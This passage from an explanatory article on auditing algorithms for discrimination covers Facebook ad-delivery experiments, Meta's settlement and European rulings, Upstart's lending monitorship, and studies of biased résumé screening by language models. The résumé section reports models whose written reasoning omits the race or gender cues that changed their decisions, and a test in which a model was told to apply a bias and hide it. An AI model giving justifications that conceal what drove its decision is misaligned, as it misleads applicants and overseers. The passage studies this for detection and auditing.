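| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is qualified to deliver groceries, so if Facebook shows the Instacart advert to a larger share of women than the Domino's advert, qualifications can't be the reason. The researchers ran each pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, spending $50 on each advert, and repeated the test with three audiences on each site.

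They compared the two adverts in a pair with a standard test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of each advert's views that went to women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views, and s is the share for both adverts together. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time. In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 232 of the Instacart advert's 426 views (54.5%) and 233 of the Domino's advert's 474 (49.2%), leaving out views where the viewer's sex was unknown. This gives a Z of about 1.6, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

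On Facebook, all nine comparisons were significant, and in each pair the advert from the employer or trade with more women went to a larger share of women. Z was at least 11 in all the sales job comparisons. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons passed the threshold, with a Z of 2.15. Nine tests of an unbiased system would produce at least one false positive about 37% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence of bias on LinkedIn.

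It doesn't show that LinkedIn is unbiased either. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, and LinkedIn withheld the county for between 31% and 43% of the views they examined. With samples as small as the one above, the test would miss a true gap of five percentage points about two-thirds of the time. The LinkedIn runs are more useful as a check on the method, since they show that it doesn't produce a finding of bias everywhere it's used.

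The researchers had asked both sites to find people likely to respond, as most employers would, so Facebook could say it was only doing what the advertiser requested. To test this, the researchers ran the Facebook adverts again with the "reach" setting, which asks Facebook to show an advert to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant. Imana and colleagues hold Facebook responsible for those seven.

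However, the experiment can't rule out that women were more likely than equally qualified men to click on the Instacart advert, and that Facebook's model predicted this correctly. The researchers respond that the law makes an exception for qualifications, and a platform's wish for more clicks is not a qualification. The defence that the model was accurate would therefore fail for much the same reason as it did with the health-care model, which predicted cost accurately and still passed over sicker patients.

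### Cause and intent

Neither experiment shows why the model favoured one sex for a given advert. It might have used the sex users entered on their profiles, inferred it from the pages they liked, or learned from who had clicked on earlier Domino's adverts. Any of these could produce the same delivery figures, so an auditor would need the model's inputs, its internal activity or the help of Facebook's engineers to tell them apart.

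The figures also don't show intent. A company that wanted as many clicks as possible, and never considered users' sex, could have built the system the researchers tested. The method can't identify anyone who missed a vacancy, because Facebook reports totals, not names. A claimant could use the results as evidence of a pattern but would need other evidence to show personal harm.

### The American settlement

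The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, days before Ali and colleagues first released their results. According to Ali and colleagues, the company replied that HUD had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system discriminated.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. In *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the department calls the case its first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged disparate impact. It also alleged disparate treatment, claiming that Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. Delivery figures alone could not have proved this second allegation, which concerns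 inputs and design. The department says it based the lawsuit partly on HUD's investigation and does not mention the academic experiments. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. It also agreed to withdraw a tool that found users resembling a group the advertiser had chosen, and to build a system to correct the delivery of housing adverts. The settlement required Meta to bring the skew in delivery below a stated level, but not to explain what caused it.

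The resulting Variance Reduction System compares two audiences. One is the eligible audience, meaning the users the advertiser aimed at, weighted by how many adverts of any kind they saw in the past 30 days. The other is the audience that actually saw the advert. For each trait the system calculates

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

adding up over the groups. If men are 50% of the eligible audience but 42% of the actual one, the variance for sex is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08, or 8%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to bring the audiences closer together. Since Meta doesn't ask users their race, it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

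In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice and Meta agreed on targets, which the department set out in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% for sex on 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and for estimated race on 81.0%. Guidehouse, a consultancy, would check compliance, and court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

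### Testing the remedy

Meanwhile, Imana and Korolova had worked with Heidemann to apply the method to race and to adverts for colleges in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). In 2025 they tested the new system, again as ordinary customers. They ran identical adverts with and without the "housing" label, which switches the system on. The adverts were for things such as hair products, golf and insurance, because Facebook might have rejected a real housing advert without the label.

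Without the system, the variance for race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers couldn't see the eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the results of the adverts that had the system on. Those adverts were therefore likely to come out close to the estimate, which makes the figures less impressive than they look.

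A further test, which does not depend on that estimate, examined Meta's voluntary extension of the system to job and credit adverts. When the researchers labelled a hair-product advert "housing", 43–44% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it "employment" or "credit", the figure was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% it reached with no label. The test used a single advert shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary correction did much less than the one it was legally required to make for housing adverts. Black-box testing lets an auditor check whether a fix works without knowing what caused the fault.

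Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The settlement measures variance by views rather than people, so an advert seen once each by 100 men and 100 times by one woman has zero variance. Every covered advert also counts equally. In a sample of political adverts on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the views, so if housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers don't say that Meta did this. They did find that the system disadvantaged advertisers and users, as adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average with it on.

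Guidehouse would have trouble noticing some of these problems. The department says Meta must supply any information needed to verify compliance. But according to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta provides and runs no test adverts. Meta also proposed Guidehouse and pays it, though the department had to consent. Test adverts would give Guidehouse at least some evidence that hadn't passed through Meta.

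### Europe asks Meta for the explanation

The European cases began with Global Witness, a British campaign group. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral pictures and wording, and paid Facebook to show them. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the results to Anadolu Ajansı in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Facebook showed adverts for electricians and mechanics mostly to men, and adverts for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results, and the campaigners complained to the equality bodies in both countries.

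These tests were simpler than the 2021 experiment because they did not pair jobs with similar qualifications. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights still found them sufficient to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. Meta then had to refute this presumption, and the Institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that it had failed to. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the campaigners, says the Institute also found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any stereotyping, and had not shown that it did so.

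This changes what a black-box audit has to achieve. In the Dutch case, the campaigners had to show a pattern that called for an explanation. Meta, which had the model, the data and the engineers, then had to provide one. If Facebook had a legitimate reason for delivering the adverts as it did, Meta was best placed to demonstrate it.

A duty to monitor and correct a large neural network can be fair even if its owner cannot explain its behaviour either, because the duty does not require a full explanation. Meta could have measured the results and adjusted them, as it was already doing with housing adverts in the United States. A more serious worry is that a badly designed test could raise a presumption against a sound system. The operator can respond with its own, much better data, though this might be expensive for a small company.

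The campaigners had also complained about age, and their tests showed that some age groups saw certain adverts more than others, but Bannor says the Institute found no age discrimination. Bannor also says that Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and gender. If so, the proceedings provided direct evidence about the model's inputs that years of test adverts could not provide.

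Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The company declined to comment on the ruling, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for showing job adverts treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination, and it gave Meta three months to fix this. Global Witness had brought the complaint with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, as Digital Watch reports in *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Meta rejected the decision on 4 November, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

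## A lender opens its credit model to an outside monitor

Upstart, an American company whose software decides loan applications for banks, let the law firm Relman Colfax study its model and build alternatives to it, while the researchers who tested Facebook had to work from outside. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than White applicants and that a fairer version was probably workable. But Upstart and the firm never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for fairness.

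### Why Upstart agreed

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, criticised lenders that used information about applicants' education. It reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, and five senators wrote to the company with their own concerns.

The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, joined the campaign. That December the two groups and Upstart signed the Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which records the groups' concern that the platform might have an unjustified disparate impact on Black borrowers. Relman Colfax became the independent monitor. The three signatories also wanted public reports on a real lending model, because hardly any existed.

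Upstart changed its model before the tests began. It switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one minority college earn $44,000, 10% above their group's average, the model treats that college as 10% above average overall. The monitor tested only the altered model, so nobody knows whether these changes helped Black applicants.

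### What the monitor could see

Upstart's main model predicts the chance that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs the lender interest. Pricing software turns the predictions into an interest rate. If the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum, the applicant gets no offer.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, described its work in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) and in further reports under the same title in 2022 and 2024. Upstart supplied applicants' data, a list of the model's inputs and its pricing software. The monitor's technical consultants built a working copy of the main model, tested changes on it, and planned to retrain promising versions in Upstart's systems to confirm the results.

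This is close to the access that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted the law to guarantee, but Upstart gave it voluntarily. The access was conditional on safeguards for confidential data, which made the work much slower than an internal test would have been. For the first proxy tests, the monitor saw generic labels instead of the inputs' names. The public reports leave out many of the results.

Upstart doesn't ask applicants their race, so the monitor estimated it from surname and address. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White counts as half a person in each group. If White applicants do better than Black applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood, this method makes the gap look smaller than it is.

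### The gap in approvals

The monitor used the impact ratio for approvals, with White applicants as the comparison group. It looked for alternatives if the ratio fell below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax argues a stricter threshold makes sense for an automated model, because a developer can change the inputs and measure the effect far more precisely than an employer can with a hiring procedure.

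To compare interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary across all applicants. For example, if the average rate were 22% for Black applicants and 20% for White applicants, and the standard deviation were 8 percentage points, the result would be 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The monitor treated results above 0.30 as large enough to matter.

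In early 2021, Black applicants and women both had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. It was still below 0.90 in early 2022. The public reports don't say how far below. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, though none of these differences reached 0.30.

The monitor deliberately did not adjust for credit scores or other measures of risk. Comparing only applicants with equal credit scores would have assumed that the score was fair and that no equally useful score would exclude fewer Black applicants. But the raw gap can't show how much of the difference is due to real differences in risk. Relman Colfax says that credit models often show such a gap for at least one group, and that it does not prove a violation. Upstart called the problem industry-wide and blamed decades of racial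 inequity, including in credit scores, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

### Testing for proxies

The other question was whether any of Upstart's inputs stood in for race. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, describe a general test in which an auditor hides the race column and tries to predict race from the other inputs. If no one can predict it better than chance, those inputs carry no usable information about race.

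Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for this. If 12% of borrowers are Black, a program that labels everyone "not Black" is right 88% of the time even though it can't tell the groups apart. Adler and colleagues therefore average the error rates of the two groups to get a balanced error rate. This program mislabels 0% of the other borrowers and 100% of the Black borrowers, so its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

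Being able to predict race doesn't prove that the lending model uses the information. To test that, Adler and colleagues alter the other inputs as little as possible until they no longer reveal race, then run the unchanged model on the altered data. Suppose the income at the 30th percentile is $30,000 among Black applicants and $40,000 among White applicants. The method would give people at that point in either group an income of $35,000. The influence of race is then

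influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

An outsider can do this with black-box access and a set of records. But the method alters one input at a time, so it may fail to remove information that only a combination of inputs reveals. It also measures lost accuracy, but a model could treat two groups very differently even if its overall accuracy depends little on race.

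Relman Colfax used the first step, prediction. It trained simple models to guess borrowers' traits from all of Upstart's inputs and compared their guesses with random ones based on the size of each group. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a label is right with what share of each group the model finds. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees.

| Trait | Random guess | Linear model | Random forest |
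|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor concluded that the inputs were weak predictors of race and sex but good predictors of age. The result for race is less reassuring than it looks because the race labels were themselves estimated from names and addresses, and errors in them would make any model seem worse at predicting race. It's also not obvious why a rise from 0.649 to 0.748 for sex is too small to matter.

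No single input stood out as a predictor of race. Because many inputs were nearly identical, the monitor also merged them into combined measures that didn't overlap. It had to remove another 200 or so of these measures before a model could predict race no better than random guessing. Relman Colfax takes this as evidence that none of them was a strong proxy for race. It also means that weak information about race was spread across many inputs, and a complex model can combine and use it.

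Age needed a further test, because lenders commonly treat a variable as a "close proxy" only if it helps the model solely or largely because it reveals a protected trait. The monitor trained the lending model separately on younger and older borrowers, each time with and without the suspect inputs, such as the year of an applicant's last degree. In a group where everyone is under 62, an input can't help by separating the old from the young. The suspect inputs still improved accuracy slightly in at least one of the groups, so they did more than separate older borrowers from younger ones. Upstart already capped such inputs at a maximum value so that the model couldn't use them to distinguish the oldest borrowers, and it agreed to apply stricter caps to some.

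The monitor could not fully rule out proxies. A model may combine harmless inputs into an internal value that tracks race, and these tests do not examine internal values. The random forest can also combine inputs, so its low score is some evidence against a strong hidden proxy. But the forest did worse than the plain linear model, so it can't have extracted all the available information. In language models, researchers look for internal values of this kind directly by reading the model's activations.

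### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Another tool, feature attribution, divides a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. The most common version, SHAP, adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing winnings among players who cooperate. Input i gets the share

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such set. The result is the average change in the prediction when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one by one.

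Suppose a model uses only income and debt. Its average predicted risk of default is 10%. For one applicant, the prediction is 16% if only income is known, 14% if only debt is known and 24% if both are known.

income's share = ½(16 − 10) + ½(24 − 14) = 8 points

debt's share = ½(14 − 10) + ½(24 − 16) = 6 points

The shares add up to 14 points, which is how far the applicant's 24% is above the average. A lender could then tell the applicant that income was the main reason for the refusal.

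The phrase "when only the inputs in S are known" doesn't specify how to fill in the missing inputs. The model needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose, and the choice matters a great deal when inputs are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants live in postcode P and went to college C, and the other half did neither. The model ignores college and predicts a 20% risk for people in postcode P and 10% for everyone else, so the average prediction is 15%.

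For an applicant from postcode P and college C, one method fills in an unknown postcode by drawing at random from all applicants, whatever their college. Knowing the college then leaves the prediction at 15%, so the college's share is zero and the postcode's share is 5 points. Another method draws only from applicants who went to the same college. They all live in postcode P, so knowing the college moves the prediction to 20%, and the two inputs get 2.5 points each. If college C is a historically Black college, the choice of method determines whether the explanation attributes none of the refusal to the college or half of it.

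Both calculations are correct. The first identifies which input the model uses, but it requires made-up applicants, such as people who went to college C and live elsewhere. The second measures what each input reveals, but it gives credit to an input the model doesn't use. A lender could also change the first method's result by replacing the model with one that uses college and ignores postcode. Every real applicant would get the same prediction as before, but the method would attribute those predictions to college instead of postcode.

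Upstart's model has many overlapping inputs. The monitor used SHAP only as a final check, on a group of inputs that predicted age but that Upstart couldn't cap. Upstart calculated these inputs' contributions for 100,000 applicants and found them nearly identical for older and younger people. This result fits the monitor's other evidence but would be weak on its own.

Different attribution methods also give conflicting results in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, including one about credit and one about criminal records. They found that the methods often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most and in what order, and that the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. The research organisation FinRegLab got more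 encouraging results when it tested commercial tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind a model's decisions, but quality varied from tool to tool. Developers can also manipulate such explanations, so an auditor should check a company's own explanations before accepting them.

### Searching for a fairer model

An auditor who can retrain a model can change its inputs and see how approvals change, without having to determine which input causes a disparity. This matters legally because a lender may have to adopt a less discriminatory model that serves its business needs as well as the old one.

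The monitor's software tried many combinations of inputs. For each one, it adjusted the model's technical settings, retrained the model, and measured accuracy and the gaps between groups. The monitor allowed small losses for other groups, but would not recommend a model that created a new gap of practical importance for one of them. In its hypothetical example, a model that raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 could be acceptable even if the ratio for women falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

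The monitor then had to decide how much accuracy Upstart could reasonably lose. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better. To calculate the score, Upstart splits its data into equal portions, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every portion. The scores vary from portion to portion, so the average is uncertain. The monitor estimated that repeating the process with different portions would give an average within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95%. It proposed that Upstart accept any fairer model whose average error was no more than 10 points worse.

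The search produced two serious candidates, which Relman Colfax calls Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

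Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly from either model, while its banks and investors would have borne the expected losses. The profit figures rest on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor found that all three models predicted more defaults on older loans than occurred.

Lending to people who can't repay would harm them too. Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the existing model did, so its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment. Model 4 would have rejected fewer applicants able to repay but approved more who would default. The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so neither candidate was used.

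Upstart knows how a loan turned out only if it approved the application, just as an employer may have records only of the people it hired. So none of these models could learn from reliable borrowers whom earlier versions had wrongly refused.

### Where the parties stopped agreeing

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before every update. It rejected the 10-point allowance, arguing that banks and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy and that the two models should be compared directly on the same data. A made-up example shows why the two methods give different answers.

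| Portion of data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Fairer model's error | 105 | 124 | 96 | 115 | 135 | 115 |

The existing model's average has an uncertainty of about 7 points either way. The fairer model's 115 is within that range, so the monitor would accept the fairer model. But it is worse on all five portions, by 4 to 6 points each, so Upstart would conclude that it is definitely less accurate and reject it.

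Upstart has the stronger statistical argument. A hard portion of data raises both models' errors, and comparing the models directly cancels that out. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing, which has nothing to do with how much accuracy a lender needs. If the monitor had used 15 test results, as Upstart does, the range would have been about 5 points instead of 10. Model 2 would have narrowly passed either way.

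The monitor has a stronger argument that the loss in accuracy matters little. It trained a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative beat the original on two of five portions. The monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to drop, so the test wasn't a clean forecast. Still, it suggests that the loan market can change enough within months to outweigh a difference of this size. Relman Colfax adds that some lenders already accept larger drops in accuracy for fairness.

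Upstart's developers have already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on the error measure, so a fairer version will usually score at least slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that a lender with Upstart's rule would therefore rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its tests could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach can reduce gaps substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify. The company also proposed cheaper loans for disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the campaign groups and the monitor declined to collaborate on this. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without a court ruling on the dispute.

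Upstart's *2025 Access to Credit Report* now compares the company's model with a traditional lending model, again using estimated race. This comparison may show whether Upstart is fairer than its competitors, but it can't show whether a fairer version of Upstart's own model was available, which is what the monitor was trying to find out.

### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders and courts shouldn't need most of these tools. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because one that always matched the model would make the original unnecessary. She wants developers to use models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a points system where each answer adds a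 known amount to the score.

Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than complex ones when the inputs are meaningful facts such as income and past defaults, which counters the usual objection to them. For example, a handful of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain important decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

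That rule would run into the same dispute as the search for a fairer model, because someone would have to define "equally accurate." Upstart could argue that even a small loss of accuracy would drive investors away. The monitor couldn't rule out hidden proxies, so it suggested that Upstart keep weighing more readable designs against the benefits of its current one. One possible benefit it listed was that a flexible model might make racial gaps easier to reduce.

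In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019), Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any simple prediction rule of the type they study, there is a more complex rule that is both more efficient and more equitable. The simple rule treats different people the same, so it misses the strongest candidates in a disadvantaged group. But the proof shows only that a better complex rule exists. A company optimising for profit may build a different complex rule, which outsiders will find harder to check than a simple one.

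### Earnest, a lender that did not test

The student lender Earnest used a model of roughly the kind that Rudin prefers, but in July 2025 it still agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The office announced the settlement in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) and published the full terms in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

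At first, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with inputs and weights that people had chosen. Until September 2017, one input was the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The attorney general alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The input had its own subscore, so anyone who examined the scorecard could have seen it, but Earnest allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

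Until 2018, Earnest's staff could overrule the model, for example to give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm, and had no set way of recording why. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest allegedly designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier decisions, so any bias in those decisions could have carried over.

The company also allegedly gave some rejected applicants the wrong reasons. Staff chose from a drop-down menu that left out some of the educational inputs, and if the real reason wasn't there, they picked another. When the software that generated reasons failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how it had produced that result.

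The attorney general had legal powers that Upstart's monitor lacked, and obtained binding commitments. Earnest must keep records of its algorithms, training data and test results, test its lending models every year, and have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models. These duties resemble the record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. But the settlement contains no approval rates or measured gaps, so outsiders can learn much less about how Earnest's model behaved than about how Upstart's did.

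Earnest must also stop using college default rates and college rankings. A retrained model may still pick up much of their effect from other inputs, such as income or the size of an applicant's debts. The annual tests could reveal this, but Earnest may run them itself.

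## Language models that screen résumés, tested from outside and inside

When an employer asks a general language model whether to interview an applicant, an auditor can run paired tests, though there is no target variable to examine. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can also alter its activations and see whether its decisions change. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used both methods in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

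### The same résumé under different names

The study used about 110 real résumés from people in information technology, each in four versions with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. Each model acted as a screening agent, received one version at a time and output yes or no to interviewing the candidate.

Earlier studies ran similar tests with short prompts and found that telling a model not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks kept such instructions, in four wordings, and added details a real employer might include. The main version of the prompt named Meta as the employer, listed the job locations and quoted the company's careers page on its culture. The table averages results over the four instructions for the models with public weights. A positive gap means the model accepted a larger share of Black applicants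 than of White applicants.

| Model | Racial gap, simple prompt | Racial gap, Meta prompt | Applicants accepted, simple prompt | Applicants accepted, Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 points | 10.3 points | 86% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points | 87% | 40% |

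Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Every clear gap favoured Black over White applicants or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

The wording of the instruction affected the gap in ways an employer could not have predicted. When the instruction expressly forbade discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them, Mistral's gap was 4 points, but Gemma-3 12B's was still 10. When it warned instead that a language model might favour one group even with good intentions, Mistral's gap was 13 points.

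Meta's careers page praised diversity, which might have explained the direction of the bias. The researchers deleted those passages and retested the three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same. Prompts describing General Motors or Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the explanation may be how many applicants the model accepts. Suppose a model in effect scores each résumé from 0 to 10, adds 0.2 for a Black-sounding name, and accepts applicants above a cut-off. The added 0.2 will hardly ever change a decision if the cut-off is 3 and few résumés score near 3, but it often will if the cut-off is 6 and many score near 6. In the table, the two models whose acceptance rates fell furthest also developed the largest gaps.

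Other results fit this explanation. When the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, they accepted most applicants and the racial gap mostly disappeared. When the prompt also told them to accept only about the top 10%, they became stricter and the gap came back. Karvonen and Marks treat these shifts as unpredictable. If the cut-off explains much of the change, the simple tests may have found little bias because they contained too few close decisions. Auditors with grey-box access would avoid this problem by measuring the probability of a "yes".

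A gap in percentage points can also look small when the employer is selective. With one of the strictest prompts, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men. The gap is 6.3 points, but men were accepted at half the rate of women, an impact ratio of 0.50, which is far below the four-fifths benchmark. US law on disparate treatment also protects men and White applicants, so the direction of these gaps would not excuse an employer.

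### A college instead of a name

Removing names from résumés is a common precaution against bias. To test it, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant was active in a college's tech alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same two cities and have mostly White students.

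With the Meta prompt, all four models with public weights favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by 2 to 8 points on average. A college also signals prestige, and Morehouse is a men's college, so these figures alone don't prove that the models responded to race. The researchers' best evidence that the models did so comes from the edit to the activations.

### What the models wrote about their decisions

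Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer might keep this text as a record of why it rejected an applicant. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for references to race or gender, both by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it. They found none, even in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased.

They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. One belonged to a military network specialist with about 20 years' experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When it was Todd Baker, the model wrote that a mostly government and military background might keep him out of the top tier, and rejected him. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so someone reviewing files one at a time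 would probably find nothing wrong.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences on a model's decisions that its reasoning leaves out. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might affect decisions. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the detail strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. The system keeps a detail only if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

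The researchers applied this to seven models, using résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study. They found an unstated preference for women in five models and for applicants with Black-sounding names in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points. In a separate test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious concern in one version of an application and as acceptable in the other.

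To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias and conceal it in 40 test cases. The method caught 34 of them. It also correctly set aside another 40 cases in which the model stated its bias openly. But all 80 cases contained a bias, so this check doesn't measure the method's false-alarm rate on unbiased models.

One of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, often did mention demographics. For one applicant it wrote "Demographics: Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)". In university admissions it sometimes cited diversity as a reason to accept someone. In loan decisions it noted an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. So a mention of race does not prove that race affected the decision, and the absence of one is very weak evidence that it didn't.

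### Finding a direction and neutralising it

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activations to try to stop them from using information about race and gender. They found the directions that represent this information using a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios instead of the résumés. If the edit then worked on real résumés, it could not be because they had fitted it to those résumés.

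For race, they ran the model on scenarios about White people and on scenarios about Black people, and averaged the activations at each layer. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋. They divided the difference by σ, which measures how much each number in the activation normally varies, so that a few numbers with a very wide range would not dominate:

d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero. Dividing d by its own length gives u, a direction of length 1. The position of an activation v along this direction is its projection, v·u, found by multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding up the products. The researchers then calculated the midpoint between the two groups' average positions:

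b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender, and applied both corrections at every layer and for every word or word fragment.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The average for White people is (5, 7), the average for Black people is (1, 1), and the normal variation is (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (4, 6). Dividing each number by its variation gives (4, 3), ignoring the 0.0001. This vector has length 5, so u is (0.8, 0.6). The two averages lie at 8.2 and 1.4 along this direction, and the midpoint is 4.8.

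Now suppose a résumé with a White-sounding name produces the activation (6, 5), and the same résumé with a Black-sounding name produces (2.8, 2.6). Their positions along u are 7.8 and 3.8. The edit moves the first back by 3 and the second forward by 1:

(6, 5) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.6, 3.2)

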